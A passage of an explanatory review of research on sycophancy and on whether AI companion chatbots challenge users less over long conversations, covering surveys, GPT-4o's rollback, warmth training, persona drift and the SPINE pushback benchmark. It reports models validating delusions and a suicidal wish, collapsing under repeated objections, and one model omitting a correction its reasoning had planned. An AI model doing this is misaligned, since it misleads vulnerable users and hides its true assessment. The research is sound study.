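# Whether AI companions challenge and disagree with users less over long interactions

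## What AI companions are and what it means for one to challenge a user

An AI companion is a chatbot that someone uses for an ongoing personal relationship, as a friend, partner or confidant. It runs on a large language model, a program that developers train on vast amounts of text to predict how writing continues, and then train further to hold a conversation. People return to the same companion for weeks or months and tell it about their quarrels, plans and fears. A human friend would sometimes object that a plan is bad, or that the boss's email was probably not an insult. The question is whether AI companions also object, and whether they do so less as the conversation or relationship grows longer.

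### Dedicated apps and general assistants

*Human-like conversational agents as social partners* (Li, Geng et al., 2026), a review of 58 sources, defines companion AI by how people use it as well as by how companies market it. The review distinguishes "companion-first" systems, designed around a relationship with the user, from "assistant-first" systems, general-purpose chatbots that people turn to for emotional support. Chatbots that deliver a structured mental-health treatment form a separate category.

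Replika, launched in 2017, is an app designed mainly for companionship. Its users name their companion, design its avatar and choose whether it is a friend or a romantic partner. *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2026) reports that Replika grew from 2 million users in early 2018 to more than 30 million by August 2024. Character.AI users instead choose from a huge number of characters written by other users, or write their own by specifying a name, a personality and rules of behaviour. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude are assistants.

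People use both companion apps and general-purpose assistants for practical tasks and for emotional support. Manoli and colleagues surveyed 101 heavy users of ChatGPT and 101 of Replika, all of whom had used their chatbot for more than three hours a week for at least a month, and interviewed 30 such users. Some used Replika as a writing assistant and ChatGPT as an emotional confidant. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,131 adult American users of Character.AI for their main reason for using it. Only 11.8% chose companionship, but 51.0% used terms such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner" when describing their chatbot in their own words.

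Most people who use chatbots for companionship also mainly use assistants. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, Rainie and Husser (2026) surveyed 1,000 American adults who use chatbots for social or emotional purposes. The most-used chatbot was ChatGPT for 54% of them, Gemini for 27% and Character.AI for 1%. So a study of how ChatGPT behaves over a long conversation covers the companion that a large share of these people use. It is weaker evidence about a Replika "partner", which runs on different instructions and perhaps a different model.

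### How many people use them

Estimates of AI companion use range from 4% to 33%, mostly because researchers count different things and different people. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 4% of US adults said they use chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports that young adults use chatbots for emotional support more often.

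A May 2026 survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), directed by Rainie and Husser, classed 27% of adult internet users as AI companion users. Its definition was broad, covering anyone who had used a chatbot in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including amusing themselves. Two thirds of this group had used one for amusement, 20% when lonely, and 9% for romantic chat. Those who had turned to a chatbot when lonely make up about 5% of online adults, which is close to Pew's figure. Question wording also affected the results. When asked whether they consider AI a friend, 31% of these users said yes, but only 17% chose "somewhat like a friend or confidante" when the alternatives were a tool and mostly a tool.

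The polling company Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that 33% of them had used AI as a companion, and that in most countries they tended to rate the relationship as middling.

### The market in December 2026

Character.AI, one of the best-known companion apps, is being sold. The company filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Earlier in the year it had settled several lawsuits that accused it of pushing teenagers towards self-harm and suicide. On 2 December it announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC had won a court-supervised auction for the app, the brand and the AI models. The winning bid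 was more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. The cash part is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). An affiliate of Disney is to pay $20 million for a non-exclusive licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims.

The sale still needs the court's approval. A hearing is due on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to close the sale at the end of the month. Forty-two state attorneys general have moved to block a sale because of the chat logs. They count more than 21 million American accounts in the data, including 2.1 million belonging to minors, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026). Character.AI says the buyer will receive adults' chat histories, so that users can continue where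 they left off, but no accounts belonging to users under 18. Because of how a language model produces a reply, a companion without those histories would respond to a user of two years as if they were new.

### How a reply comes about

When a user sends a message, the app assembles one long text called the *context*. It usually begins with the developer's instructions, which in a companion app include a description of the character. A *memory profile* may come next, which is a stored summary of facts about the user ("lives alone, often argues with her sister, likes to be called Jo") that the app adds to later conversations. The earlier turns of the current conversation follow (a *turn* is one user message and the chatbot's reply), and the new message comes last.

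From the context the model computes a probability for every word, or fragment of a word, that could come next. The software picks one, usually from among the likelier candidates, attaches it to the end of the text and runs the computation again. It repeats this until the model produces a marker that ends the reply. In compact form, the app draws its reply from

*P*(reply | instructions, memory profile, earlier turns, new message; weights),

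where the weights are the billions of numbers that training has fixed. Chatting does not alter them. At the next message the app sends the whole text through the same model again, one turn longer than before.

For the model, a six-month "relationship" exists only as the earlier turns and profile text that the app has put into the context. That text is often a poor record. A context has a maximum length, and when a conversation outgrows it, the app must drop the oldest turns or replace them with a summary. A profile might keep the line "feels let down by her friends" but lose the fact that the chatbot had questioned that impression. Users write part of the context too. In Rainie and Husser's survey, 28% had given their chatbot instructions on how to treat them and 16% had customised its personality. Somebody who asks for a gentle, supportive companion may hear few objections from the first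 day, before a long interaction could have had any effect.

### Challenge, sycophancy and a cancelled dinner

A chatbot *challenges* a user when it disagrees, corrects a claim, questions an interpretation or advises against a plan. *Sycophancy* is agreement, praise or validation beyond what the facts or the user's interests warrant. Developers usually train chatbots with methods that reward replies people rate highly, which can encourage sycophancy. Sycophancy can be divided into two kinds, and a chatbot could show one without the other. *Agreement sycophancy* is excessive affirmation of the user's actions, ideas or self-image, as when a chatbot calls a furious resignation letter brave. *Perspective sycophancy* is excessive mirroring of the user's viewpoint, as when a chatbot's answers about taxation become more left-wing for a user who has sounded left-wing.

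Much of the difficulty in studying whether AI companions challenge users comes from replies that sound warm. Suppose a user writes, "Mia cancelled dinner an hour before. She must hate me." Here are four possible replies.

| Reply | What it does with the feeling | What it does with the belief | Challenge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "That hurts, especially at such short notice." | Acknowledges it | Leaves it alone | No |
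| "It does sound as if she can't stand you. You deserve better." | Acknowledges it | Endorses it | No |
| "That hurts. Did she say why? Has she done this before?" | Acknowledges it | Questions it | Yes |
| "She doesn't hate you. People cancel dinners." | Passes over it | Contradicts it | Yes |

The first reply in the table is *emotional validation*, in which the companion treats the user's hurt as understandable and takes no position on Mia. This is not sycophantic, though a companion that offered nothing else for fifty turns would let the user's belief about Mia harden. The reply that Mia can't stand the user is sycophantic, because one cancelled dinner is no evidence of hatred. People easily confuse validating a feeling with validating an idea. One respondent to the Elon survey, for example, called AI dangerous "since it validates almost every feeling or idea". The 55% of respondents who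 agreed that AI validates their feelings were therefore not necessarily reporting a fault.

More disagreement is not always better. The chatbot claims knowledge it does not have when it flatly tells the user, "She doesn't hate you." If Mia had cancelled six times in a row and then blocked the user's number, that reply would be a comforting guess, and it would be accurate to agree that something had gone badly wrong. A chatbot that objected to everything would score perfectly on a count of challenges but be useless as a friend. A chatbot should be judged by how it responds to an *opportunity for challenge*, a user message to which a well-informed, caring person would have reason to object.

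*User pushback* is a user's objection to something the chatbot has said, such as "You don't know her, she does hate me." A chatbot may be good at raising doubts unprompted but bad at standing by them under pushback, or the reverse.

### Four things "over time" can mean

The claim that companions challenge people less over time could refer to any of four changes, each affecting a different part of the computation above.

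The question could be about later turns in one conversation. As the conversation continues, its history grows, but the model's weights and usually the profile don't change. Single conversations can get long. The 237 Character.AI users who donated their chat histories to Zhang and colleagues supplied 464,687 messages across 4,664 sessions, or about 100 messages a session.

A longer interaction could mean more stored history. When a user starts a new conversation, the app may add a profile or excerpts from old chats to the context before the user types anything. An experimenter can add or remove this material while holding everything else constant, so its effect is comparatively easy to isolate.

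Relationships that last for weeks are harder to study. The passage of time doesn't itself change a model, but over three months the user may confide more, move on to other subjects, or learn which objections the companion drops under pushback. Users who remain after three months are also a selected group, since those who disliked the companion have left. Zhang and colleagues found that longer-standing users were more intensive users, which could mean that people use companions more intensively over time or that keen users stay. Even the length of a relationship is difficult to establish by survey. The Elon center presents its figures (34% under a year, 48% one to two years) as the age of people's relationships with their chatbots, but the survey question was "How long have you been interacting with AI?" Someone on their third chatbot would answer it the same way as someone who had used only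 one.

Companies also replace the model. In August 2025, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a version of ChatGPT to which many users had become attached. Manoli and colleagues recount that after users complained, OpenAI temporarily restored the model and worked on making its successor, GPT-5, "warmer and friendlier". For those users, the weights had changed overnight, regardless of how many turns they had exchanged with the model. Li and colleagues note that providers also keep revising instructions and memory features. A year-long chat log therefore mixes all four kinds of change, and a fall in challenge between January and December would not by itself show which one caused it.

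### Level and trend

A chatbot's *level* of challenge is how often it challenges users on average, and its *trend* is how that rate changes as the interaction gets longer. In a hypothetical example, chatbot A objects at 60 of the first 100 opportunities for challenge and 40 of the last 100, while chatbot B objects at 15 of each 100. Only A has a downward trend, but even at the end it objects more than twice as often as B.

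The two problems need different remedies. B's is present from the first message, so a short test would find it. A's can be found only by measuring how often the chatbot objects both early and late, relative to how often the user gives it something to object to. A user who spends January deciding whether to leave a marriage and March swapping recipes will hear fewer objections in March, even from a chatbot that is just as willing to disagree as before. Most user reports concern how much a chatbot disagrees, not whether that changes over time. In the Elon survey, 35% said that their chatbot at times agrees with them too much, but they weren't asked whether it had always done so.

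## Why challenge might fall, or rise, as a conversation grows longer

A model's weights don't change during a conversation, so if a chatbot objects less at turn 80 than at turn 5, the cause must be in the context. Either the user is giving it less to object to, or the longer history is changing how it replies. Researchers have proposed several ways the history could do this, and most predict less challenge over time. But some explain only why a chatbot might rarely challenge users even at the start of a conversation. There is also a reason to expect more challenge as a conversation goes on.

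### Training on user approval

People tend to like agreement, and developers train chatbots partly on what people like. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company first trains a model on examples of ideal replies, then has it write its own, scores them with "reward signals", and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. The signals cover correctness and safety as well as whether users like the reply. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) trace sycophancy to raters' bias towards information that supports what they already believe. Training on their ratings therefore favours replies that supply it.

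OpenAI got this balance wrong with an update to GPT-4o that it finished rolling out on 25 April 2025. The update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new version flattered people, but it also ended up "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. Before the release, automated evaluations had looked good and users in a small trial had liked the model, but no test had measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, and the company launched it anyway.

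Training of this kind could lower the level of challenge from the first reply. It would explain a change over the conversation only if it also taught the model to fit its replies to the particular user. If someone has welcomed every kind word and bristled at every question, the model can use that history to predict which replies the person would rate highly, and it has more history to use at turn 80 than at turn 5. OpenAI's statements offer a little support for this. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve. It later added that user memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory increased it broadly.

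If a chatbot agrees in order to please, it should agree less when the user will never see the answer. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested this on four models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They took multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly and added a user's claim that a particular wrong option was right. They told the model either that the user would see its answer or that only an independent grader would. The false claim shifted the answers by about the same amount in both conditions. The same claim changed the models' answers far more often when it came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert, than when it came from the user.

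Shapira and colleagues conclude that the models gave too much weight to the user's assertion as evidence. Approval training may still have caused this. But the result counts against the idea, at least for factual questions, that a chatbot becomes more eager to please a particular person as the relationship warms.

### Consistency with earlier replies

By turn 50, the chatbot has written much of the text in its context. A model that continues text plausibly might therefore repeat its earlier behavior, such as agreeing with a user it has already agreed with forty times.

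Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, measured the effect of a single earlier answer in 22 open-weight models, meaning models whose weights anyone can download. Armstrong placed either "Yes" or "No" in the model's previous turn, as its answer to a question such as "Is chess a sport?", and then asked a different question about chess. The effect of the first answer on the second, which Armstrong calls the coupling, is

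*κ* = *ℓ*(Yes to question 2 | Yes to question 1) − *ℓ*(Yes to question 2 | No to question 1),

where *ℓ* is the logarithm of the odds. Suppose that after a "No" the model is equally likely to give either answer to the second question. With a coupling of 1, a "Yes" in the same place would raise the odds of a second "Yes" to about 2.7 to 1, a probability of 73%. The first answer influenced the second in all the models, but not always in the same direction. For some pairs of questions, a "Yes" made another "Yes" less likely.

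Other experiments suggest that a model's response to earlier text depends on whose text it is. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (2025), a model irrationally stuck to an earlier answer when it was shown as the model's own. This bias almost disappeared when the researchers attributed the answer to another model. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), researchers edited the history of a long task to include more errors, and the model then made more errors of its own at turn 100. Larger models also showed this effect. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports that models rely too heavily on their past replies in everyday conversations, carrying over errors and quirks of style.

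None of these experiments measured whether a chatbot objects to a user's bad plan. If the effect carries over, a companion that lets the first few doubtful claims pass should let more pass later, while one that questions them early should keep questioning. The average trend across many users could then be flat even though individual conversations diverge.

A result from *Recalling Too Well* (2026) fits this. The paper compares memory systems, which carry notes from old chats into new ones. In the earlier chats, the assistant had either supported or criticised a user's misconception. With a system called Zep, earlier criticism cut later sycophancy on moral questions from 24.8% to 15.7%. With another, Mem0, it made almost no difference (43.7% against 42.1%). The likely reason is that Zep's notes preserved the assistant's stance as well as the user's claim, since a companion can stay consistent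 with an earlier objection only if its memory retains it.

*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) replays a user's messages, replaces every earlier chatbot reply with the word "Acknowledged", and has the model write the last reply again. This method would directly test whether companions rarely challenge users because they stay consistent with their own earlier replies. If a companion challenged its user just as rarely with those replies replaced, consistency could not be the explanation.

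### Training for warmth

Companion apps offer users warmth, and warm people often avoid contradicting others. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether warm models do the same. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 ChatGPT replies from 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer without changing their content. They then fine-tuned (trained further) five models on the rewritten replies: GPT-4o, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and two sizes of Llama. They gave the original and warm versions the same questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

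The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the chance of a wrong answer by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness, and to 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer ("What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London").

Fine-tuning itself can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on a blunt, emotionally neutral version of the same conversations. Those models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models scored about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest Llama on one test, and they refused harmful requests about as often, so a developer who ran only those tests would have seen little wrong. Instructing a model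 to be warm, rather than training it to be, had similar but weaker and less consistent effects.

The study shows that warmth can make a companion challenge users less, but each test was a single question, so the study cannot show whether challenge declines over a conversation. It could decline if people confide more sadness as a relationship deepens, because warm companions handle sad messages worst. Messages expressing closeness to the chatbot did not significantly widen the accuracy gap, although closeness is what one would most expect to grow over the months. A researcher could test whether length itself has an effect by sending the same sad message early and late in a conversation. If the companion corrected it equally often both times, changes in the user's messages would be enough to explain the decline.

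### Persona drift

Training also gives a chatbot a character, usually a helpful assistant, and the model can drift from it during a conversation. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this *persona drift* inside three open-weight models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called *activations*. One can treat such a list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The researchers instructed each model to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and to answer the same 240 questions in each. An LLM judge, a language model that scores text in place of a human rater, checked that the model was really playing the part. The researchers averaged the activations for each role, did the same for the model behaving normally, and subtracted:

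Assistant Axis = average activations as the normal assistant − average activations across the roles.

The result is a direction in the space, with evaluators, reviewers and consultants towards the assistant end and bards, ghosts and leviathans towards the other. A separate statistical method, which looks for the direction in which the roles differ most, found a similar one in all three models. When the researchers pushed the activations away from the assistant end, the models more readily claimed to be somebody else. Qwen, for example, claimed to have been born in São Paulo when asked where it came from while playing an economist. Harder pushes often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

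Lu and colleagues studied how language models change over a conversation by having other models play the user. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four domains: coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion about AI. The models being studied stayed within the assistant's normal range in coding and writing, but whichever model played the user, they drifted well away from it in therapy-like and philosophical talk.

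But the drift had little to do with length itself. The model's position on the axis depended mostly on the user's latest message, whose content accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. Requests for checklists and technical explanations kept the model near the assistant end, while emotional disclosures and demands that it reflect on its own nature moved it away. Qwen began one conversation in the role of a broker in insider information, but returned to its normal range after a series of ordinary explanatory questions, and then refused half the time when asked to help with a fake passport.

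The persona drift explanation therefore predicts that a model will challenge users less as conversations become more intimate, but not over a long conversation about spreadsheets. If challenge fell while the model's position on the axis stayed the same, that would be evidence against this explanation.

The study measured harmful replies, so it leaves open whether drift reduces disagreement. Qwen was more likely to answer a harmful question after an opening turn that lay further from the assistant end, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. The case studies bear more directly on disagreement. In one, a simulated user who believed they were uncovering a machine consciousness mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen, which had hedged at the start, replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." In another, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind.

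Lu and colleagues also tried a remedy, *activation capping*. At selected layers they replaced the activations *h* with

*h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0),

where *v* is the Assistant Axis, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the model's position along it and *τ* is the lowest position allowed. Take *v* to have length 1 and set *τ* at 10. A position of 12 stays as it is, because the smaller of 2 and 0 is 0. A position of 7 gives −3, so the formula adds three units of *v* and brings the position up to 10. The researchers set the limit near the assistant's typical position and applied it to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

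Capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts designed to draw the model into a dangerous role, without lowering scores on four tests of ability. When the researchers replayed the case studies with the same user messages, the capped Qwen no longer reinforced the delusion, and the capped Llama treated the talk of suicide as a sign of serious distress. The case studies are a few conversations with simulated users, and none of the models was a frontier model. It is also unclear how capping would affect a companion app, because an app that tells its model to be a romantic partner has deliberately moved it away from the assistant persona, and pulling it back might spoil the character the user chose.

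### When only the user changes

A user can become increasingly convinced of a false belief even if the chatbot behaves the same way throughout. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) show this with a mathematical model in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. A *delusional spiral* is a long exchange in which user and chatbot build up a false belief together. An ideal Bayesian is someone who revises beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes.

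The model fits the cancelled dinner. Either Mia hates the user or she doesn't, and in fact she doesn't. The user starts at 50%. Each round then has four steps:

1. The user voices one of the two opinions, choosing each with a probability equal to her current belief in it.
2. The bot privately draws two pieces of evidence. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing to the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing the other way.
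3. The bot reports one piece. With probability *π*, the *sycophancy rate*, it reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced, and makes it up if necessary. Otherwise it picks a piece at random and reports it truthfully.
4. She updates her belief, on the assumption that the bot is always impartial.

Evidence that Mia hates the user has probability 3/5 if Mia does and 2/5 if she doesn't, so each such report multiplies the odds by (3/5) ÷ (2/5) = 1.5. If the user voices the fear four times in a row and the bot supports it each time, the odds grow by a factor of 1.5⁴, or about 5.

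| Round | Belief that Mia hates her, before the reply | Odds after the reply | Belief after the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 60% | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| 3 | 69% | 3.4 to 1 | 77% |
| 4 | 77% | 5.1 to 1 | 84% |

A report against the false belief divides the odds by 1.5 and takes her back one row. Her confidence in it passes 99% once she has heard twelve more reports for the belief than against it.

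The process is self-reinforcing because her belief affects what she says, which affects what she hears. If *b* is her belief that Mia hates her, the chance that the next report supports it is *πb* + (1 − *π*) × 2/5. With *π* at 0.8, that chance is 48% at the start and 75% after the four rounds in the table. Once her belief is above 52.5%, the next report is more likely than not to strengthen it.

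*π* stays fixed throughout. When she says that Mia hates her, the bot contradicts her only if it is replying impartially (a 20% chance) and the evidence it picks happens to point to the truth (a 60% chance). It therefore contradicts her 12% of the time, in round 100 as in round 1. The rate of challenges per opportunity would stay flat while she went from doubt to near certainty. So a transcript that ends in delusion is not evidence that challenge declined along the way, because a constant low rate is enough to produce that outcome.

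Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each of eleven sycophancy rates, and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. This almost never happened with an impartial bot. It was significantly more common at a rate of 0.1, and happened in half of the conversations at a rate of 1. Restricting the bot to true statements made it less common but didn't prevent it, because the bot could still choose which truths to mention. Telling the user that the bot might be sycophantic also helped, because the user could then recognize bots with very high rates. But bots with rates between 0.1 and 0.5 still misled users more often than an impartial bot did.

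The numbers depend on settings that the researchers chose for convenience. The simulated user's only source of evidence is the bot, whereas a real user could call Mia.

### When both sides change

Dohnány and colleagues propose that the chatbot shifts as well. Their title refers to *folie à deux*, a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other. In their account, the chatbot validates a user's suspicion, the user becomes surer of it and writes about it more firmly, and the model then bases its next reply on a context that includes those firmer messages. If they are right, the chatbot should challenge the user less as the user's conviction grows.

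In a test of this idea, one copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user and another played the chatbot in 300 conversations of ten turns. Each conversation opened with the user wondering whether colleagues had left them out of lunch on purpose. An LLM judge rated the paranoia in every message from 1 to 10. After controlling for how paranoid each side had already been, more paranoia in a chatbot message predicted more in the user's next message (a coefficient of 0.37), and the user's influence on the chatbot was slightly stronger (0.45).

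This is weak evidence about a trend, because the researchers instructed the chatbot to adopt one of six manners, from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing, to imitate habits that might develop over a long interaction. They did not test whether such habits do develop. Dohnány and colleagues call many aspects of their proposal speculative.

Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, put forward a similar hypothesis, in which the chatbot is sycophantic, copies the user's wording, and elaborates the user's ideas with material from the user's own life. A chatbot can keep doing this indefinitely, whereas a human listener would eventually get tired or irritated. They use *folie à deux*, or shared delusion, only as a metaphor, since a chatbot has no beliefs to share, and they note that no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion. They also cite an analysis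 of 1,319 GPT-4o conversations in which the model adapted its style mostly to the user's first message, while users gradually converged on the chatbot's style. If agreement followed the same pattern as style, the model would do most of its accommodating at the start, and challenge would decline little after that.

A replay test could check the chatbot's part in the loop, which is whether it adapts to how convinced the user sounds. The researcher would add the same questionable message to two conversation histories, one in which the user sounds unsure and one in which the user sounds convinced. If the chatbot challenged the message equally often in both, it would not be adapting, and the fixed-rate model would be the better description.

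### Why a longer history might produce more challenge

Challenge might rise as a conversation grows longer because the model has more evidence about the user's situation. If a user says only that her friend Mia cancelled dinner, the model has almost no basis for judging who is at fault. After thirty turns, the user may have described five friends who "turned against" her, each after she had accused them of something. A model that reads the whole history might then have much better grounds for asking whether Mia is really the problem.

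Experiments by Shapira and colleagues give this some support. Models followed a source more often when its stated accuracy was higher. When a user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, the models that changed their answer sided with the source more often than with the user. A history full of facts that contradict the user could therefore make a model more likely to challenge them. But the models that deferred least to users also responded least to good evidence. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's 27% of the time, compared with 78% and 98% for Claude Sonnet 5. A chatbot that resists its user's mistaken claims might therefore also be slow to notice a pattern.

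These were short exchanges about exam-style questions, and no experiment has directly tested the prediction in long personal conversations. In tests that add or remove conversation history, the history has helped some models and harmed others. The prediction also applies only if the warning signs remain in the context. It would be wrong if a model with a clear record of the pattern in its context still challenged the user no more than it would challenge a stranger.

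Some professionals think challenge should increase as a conversation grows longer. *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?* (2026) collects experts' views on breakdowns in support conversations. Several said that whether agreement helps depends on timing. One stressed the need to introduce challenge later, as the interaction develops, and another saw a problem when the system "just keeps agreeing". On this view, a companion can mostly listen in the first week, but it may be making a mistake if it still only listens in the tenth.

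### Do people disagree more as they grow closer?

Human friendships would be a useful comparison, but relationship science offers no simple trend. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* (Smith, Bradbury and Karney, 2025) applies more than 50 years of research on close relationships to chatbots, but reports no measured rate at which disagreement rises or falls with closeness.

Smith and colleagues describe features of close relationships that could make challenge either fall or rise. People come to feel close when they disclose something and the other person's response makes them feel understood, validated and cared for, which favours gentle replies. Close friends and partners also often reinforce the side of ourselves that we show them. But they can surprise us in ways that change us, and they have needs of their own, so both people have to negotiate and make sacrifices. A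 friend has a reason to complain if the user keeps ruining their evenings, and a chatbot doesn't. Smith and colleagues argue that chatbots make only superficial requests and don't require their users to negotiate differences.

People aren't reliably frank either. Ibrahim and colleagues point to research showing that people soften hard truths and tell white lies to protect a relationship, and that honesty is harder with a friend who is struggling. Chandra and colleagues mention subordinates who tell a boss what the boss wants to hear, and *co-rumination*, in which adolescent friends keep validating each other's negative thoughts and grow more anxious and depressed. So a companion that challenged a sad user less after three months might be behaving as a human friend would, though it might still be failing the user.

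## Scripted tests of disagreement turn by turn

Researchers can measure how long a chatbot keeps disagreeing by arguing with it and scoring every reply. The opening message usually relies on a false or doubtful claim, so a good first reply has to challenge it. Researchers then use a prepared script, or a second language model playing the user, to reject that reply and keep objecting for a set number of turns. An LLM judge rates how well each reply maintains the chatbot's original position.

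Two 2025 benchmarks (standard sets of test items) used short versions of this method. SYCON-Bench ran five turns of free conversation with prepared lines of persuasion, and TRUTH DECAY used multiple-choice questions. The 2026 tests mostly let the simulated user react to the chatbot's last reply, and some run much longer.

### Twenty-five turns with a user who is wrong

*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses Claude Sonnet 5 to play a confident, mistaken user who is not allowed to concede. The user opens with one of 200 questions. Half contain a false factual assumption, for example that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. The other half ask for advice that presupposes a stereotype. At each later turn, the simulated user reads the chatbot's reply, picks one of 24 tactics (23 kinds of fallacy, such as an appeal to what everybody knows, plus plain disagreement)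 and writes a one-sentence objection with a new argument.

Claude Sonnet 5 also judges the replies, scoring each from 4 (the model firmly holds the correct position) to 0 ("collapse", where the model asserts the false claim in its own voice and without conditions). The conversation ends at the first collapse or after turn 25. A human who labelled 100 replies without seeing the judge's verdicts agreed with the judge on 88% of them.

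| Model | False facts: collapsed by turn 5 | By turn 10 | By turn 25 | Stereotypes: collapsed by turn 5 | By turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 93% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 76% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 62% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 45% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The false-fact figures include two to eight questions that each model got wrong at the first turn, before anyone had objected. A five-turn test would have missed most of GPT-5.6 Terra's collapses on facts and all of its collapses on stereotypes. Tang and colleagues suggest that models resist pressure better on stereotypes because safety training penalises endorsing them, while no comparable training teaches models to maintain a correct factual answer.

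The cumulative share of conversations in which a model has given way can only rise, so a rise doesn't show that the model's resistance wears down. A model with a constant 10% chance of giving way at every turn would do so in 41% of conversations by turn 5 and 93% by turn 25. A more informative measure is how often a model gives way in the conversations where it has held out so far. After turn 5, GPT-5.6 Terra was still holding out on 75 of the false-fact questions, and it gave way on 20 of them (27%) over the next five turns. Over the three five-turn blocks after that, it gave way on 15%, 11% and 17% of those remaining. For Claude Sonnet 5, the four figures are 34%, 21%, 7% and 7%. The risk was therefore highest in the first ten turns and lower afterwards, perhaps because the questions left were the ones each model knew best. SPINE shows that a mistaken user who keeps objecting is more likely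 to get the model to give way eventually, but not that the twentieth objection works better than the fifth.

Several of the models write out their reasoning before they reply, and Tang and colleagues checked whether that reasoning still contained the correct position when the models collapsed. On false facts, it did in 83% of the collapses by Gemini and DeepSeek, and in half of those by Claude. In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave in at turn 12. Its reasoning described agreement as a lie and included a plan to add a corrective note, but the reply left the note out. These results fit poorly with the conclusion of Shapira and colleagues that models defer because they give a user's claim too much weight as evidence. Both may be right about their own setting, since Shapira and colleagues tested a single false claim and SPINE uses a dozen successive objections.

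Results also varied with the kind of pressure. Within five turns, DeepSeek V4 Pro collapsed on 50% of the false-fact questions against the adaptive user, but on 20% against SYCON-Bench's fixed script. Across all the models analysed, position strength fell on 44% of the turns that used an emotional appeal, compared with 20% for faulty logic and 22% for plain disagreement. The simulated user chose its own tactics, so it may have turned to emotion when a model's position was already weakening. If the difference is real, it matters for companions, whose users bring them hurt feelings more often than disputes about facts.

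SPINE's strict definition of collapse also misses some implicit agreement. In one conversation, the simulated user maintained that Vietnamese people are generally thieves. The model replied that a traveller needn't believe everyone in the country was out to get them, but should act as if they were. The judge did not count this as a collapse because the reply never asserted the stereotype.

### Changing one's mind and giving in

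In SPINE the user is always wrong, so any reversal by the chatbot is a mistake. Real users are sometimes right, and they know things about their own lives that the chatbot doesn't. A fair test has to distinguish between a chatbot changing its mind for good reason and one giving in.

In an invented five-turn conversation, the user says her friend Mia cancelled dinner. A sensible listener might then put the odds that Mia dislikes the user at 1 to 10. Each later message should change those odds only if the user would be more likely to send it when Mia does dislike her than when she doesn't.

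| Turn | What the user says | How much likelier if Mia dislikes her | Odds that Mia dislikes her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mia cancelled an hour before dinner, so she must hate her | (starting point) | 1 to 10 (9%) |
| 2 | The chatbot has never met Mia, and she has known her for years | No likelier | 1 to 10 (9%) |
| 3 | She has been crying all evening and needs someone on her side | No likelier | 1 to 10 (9%) |
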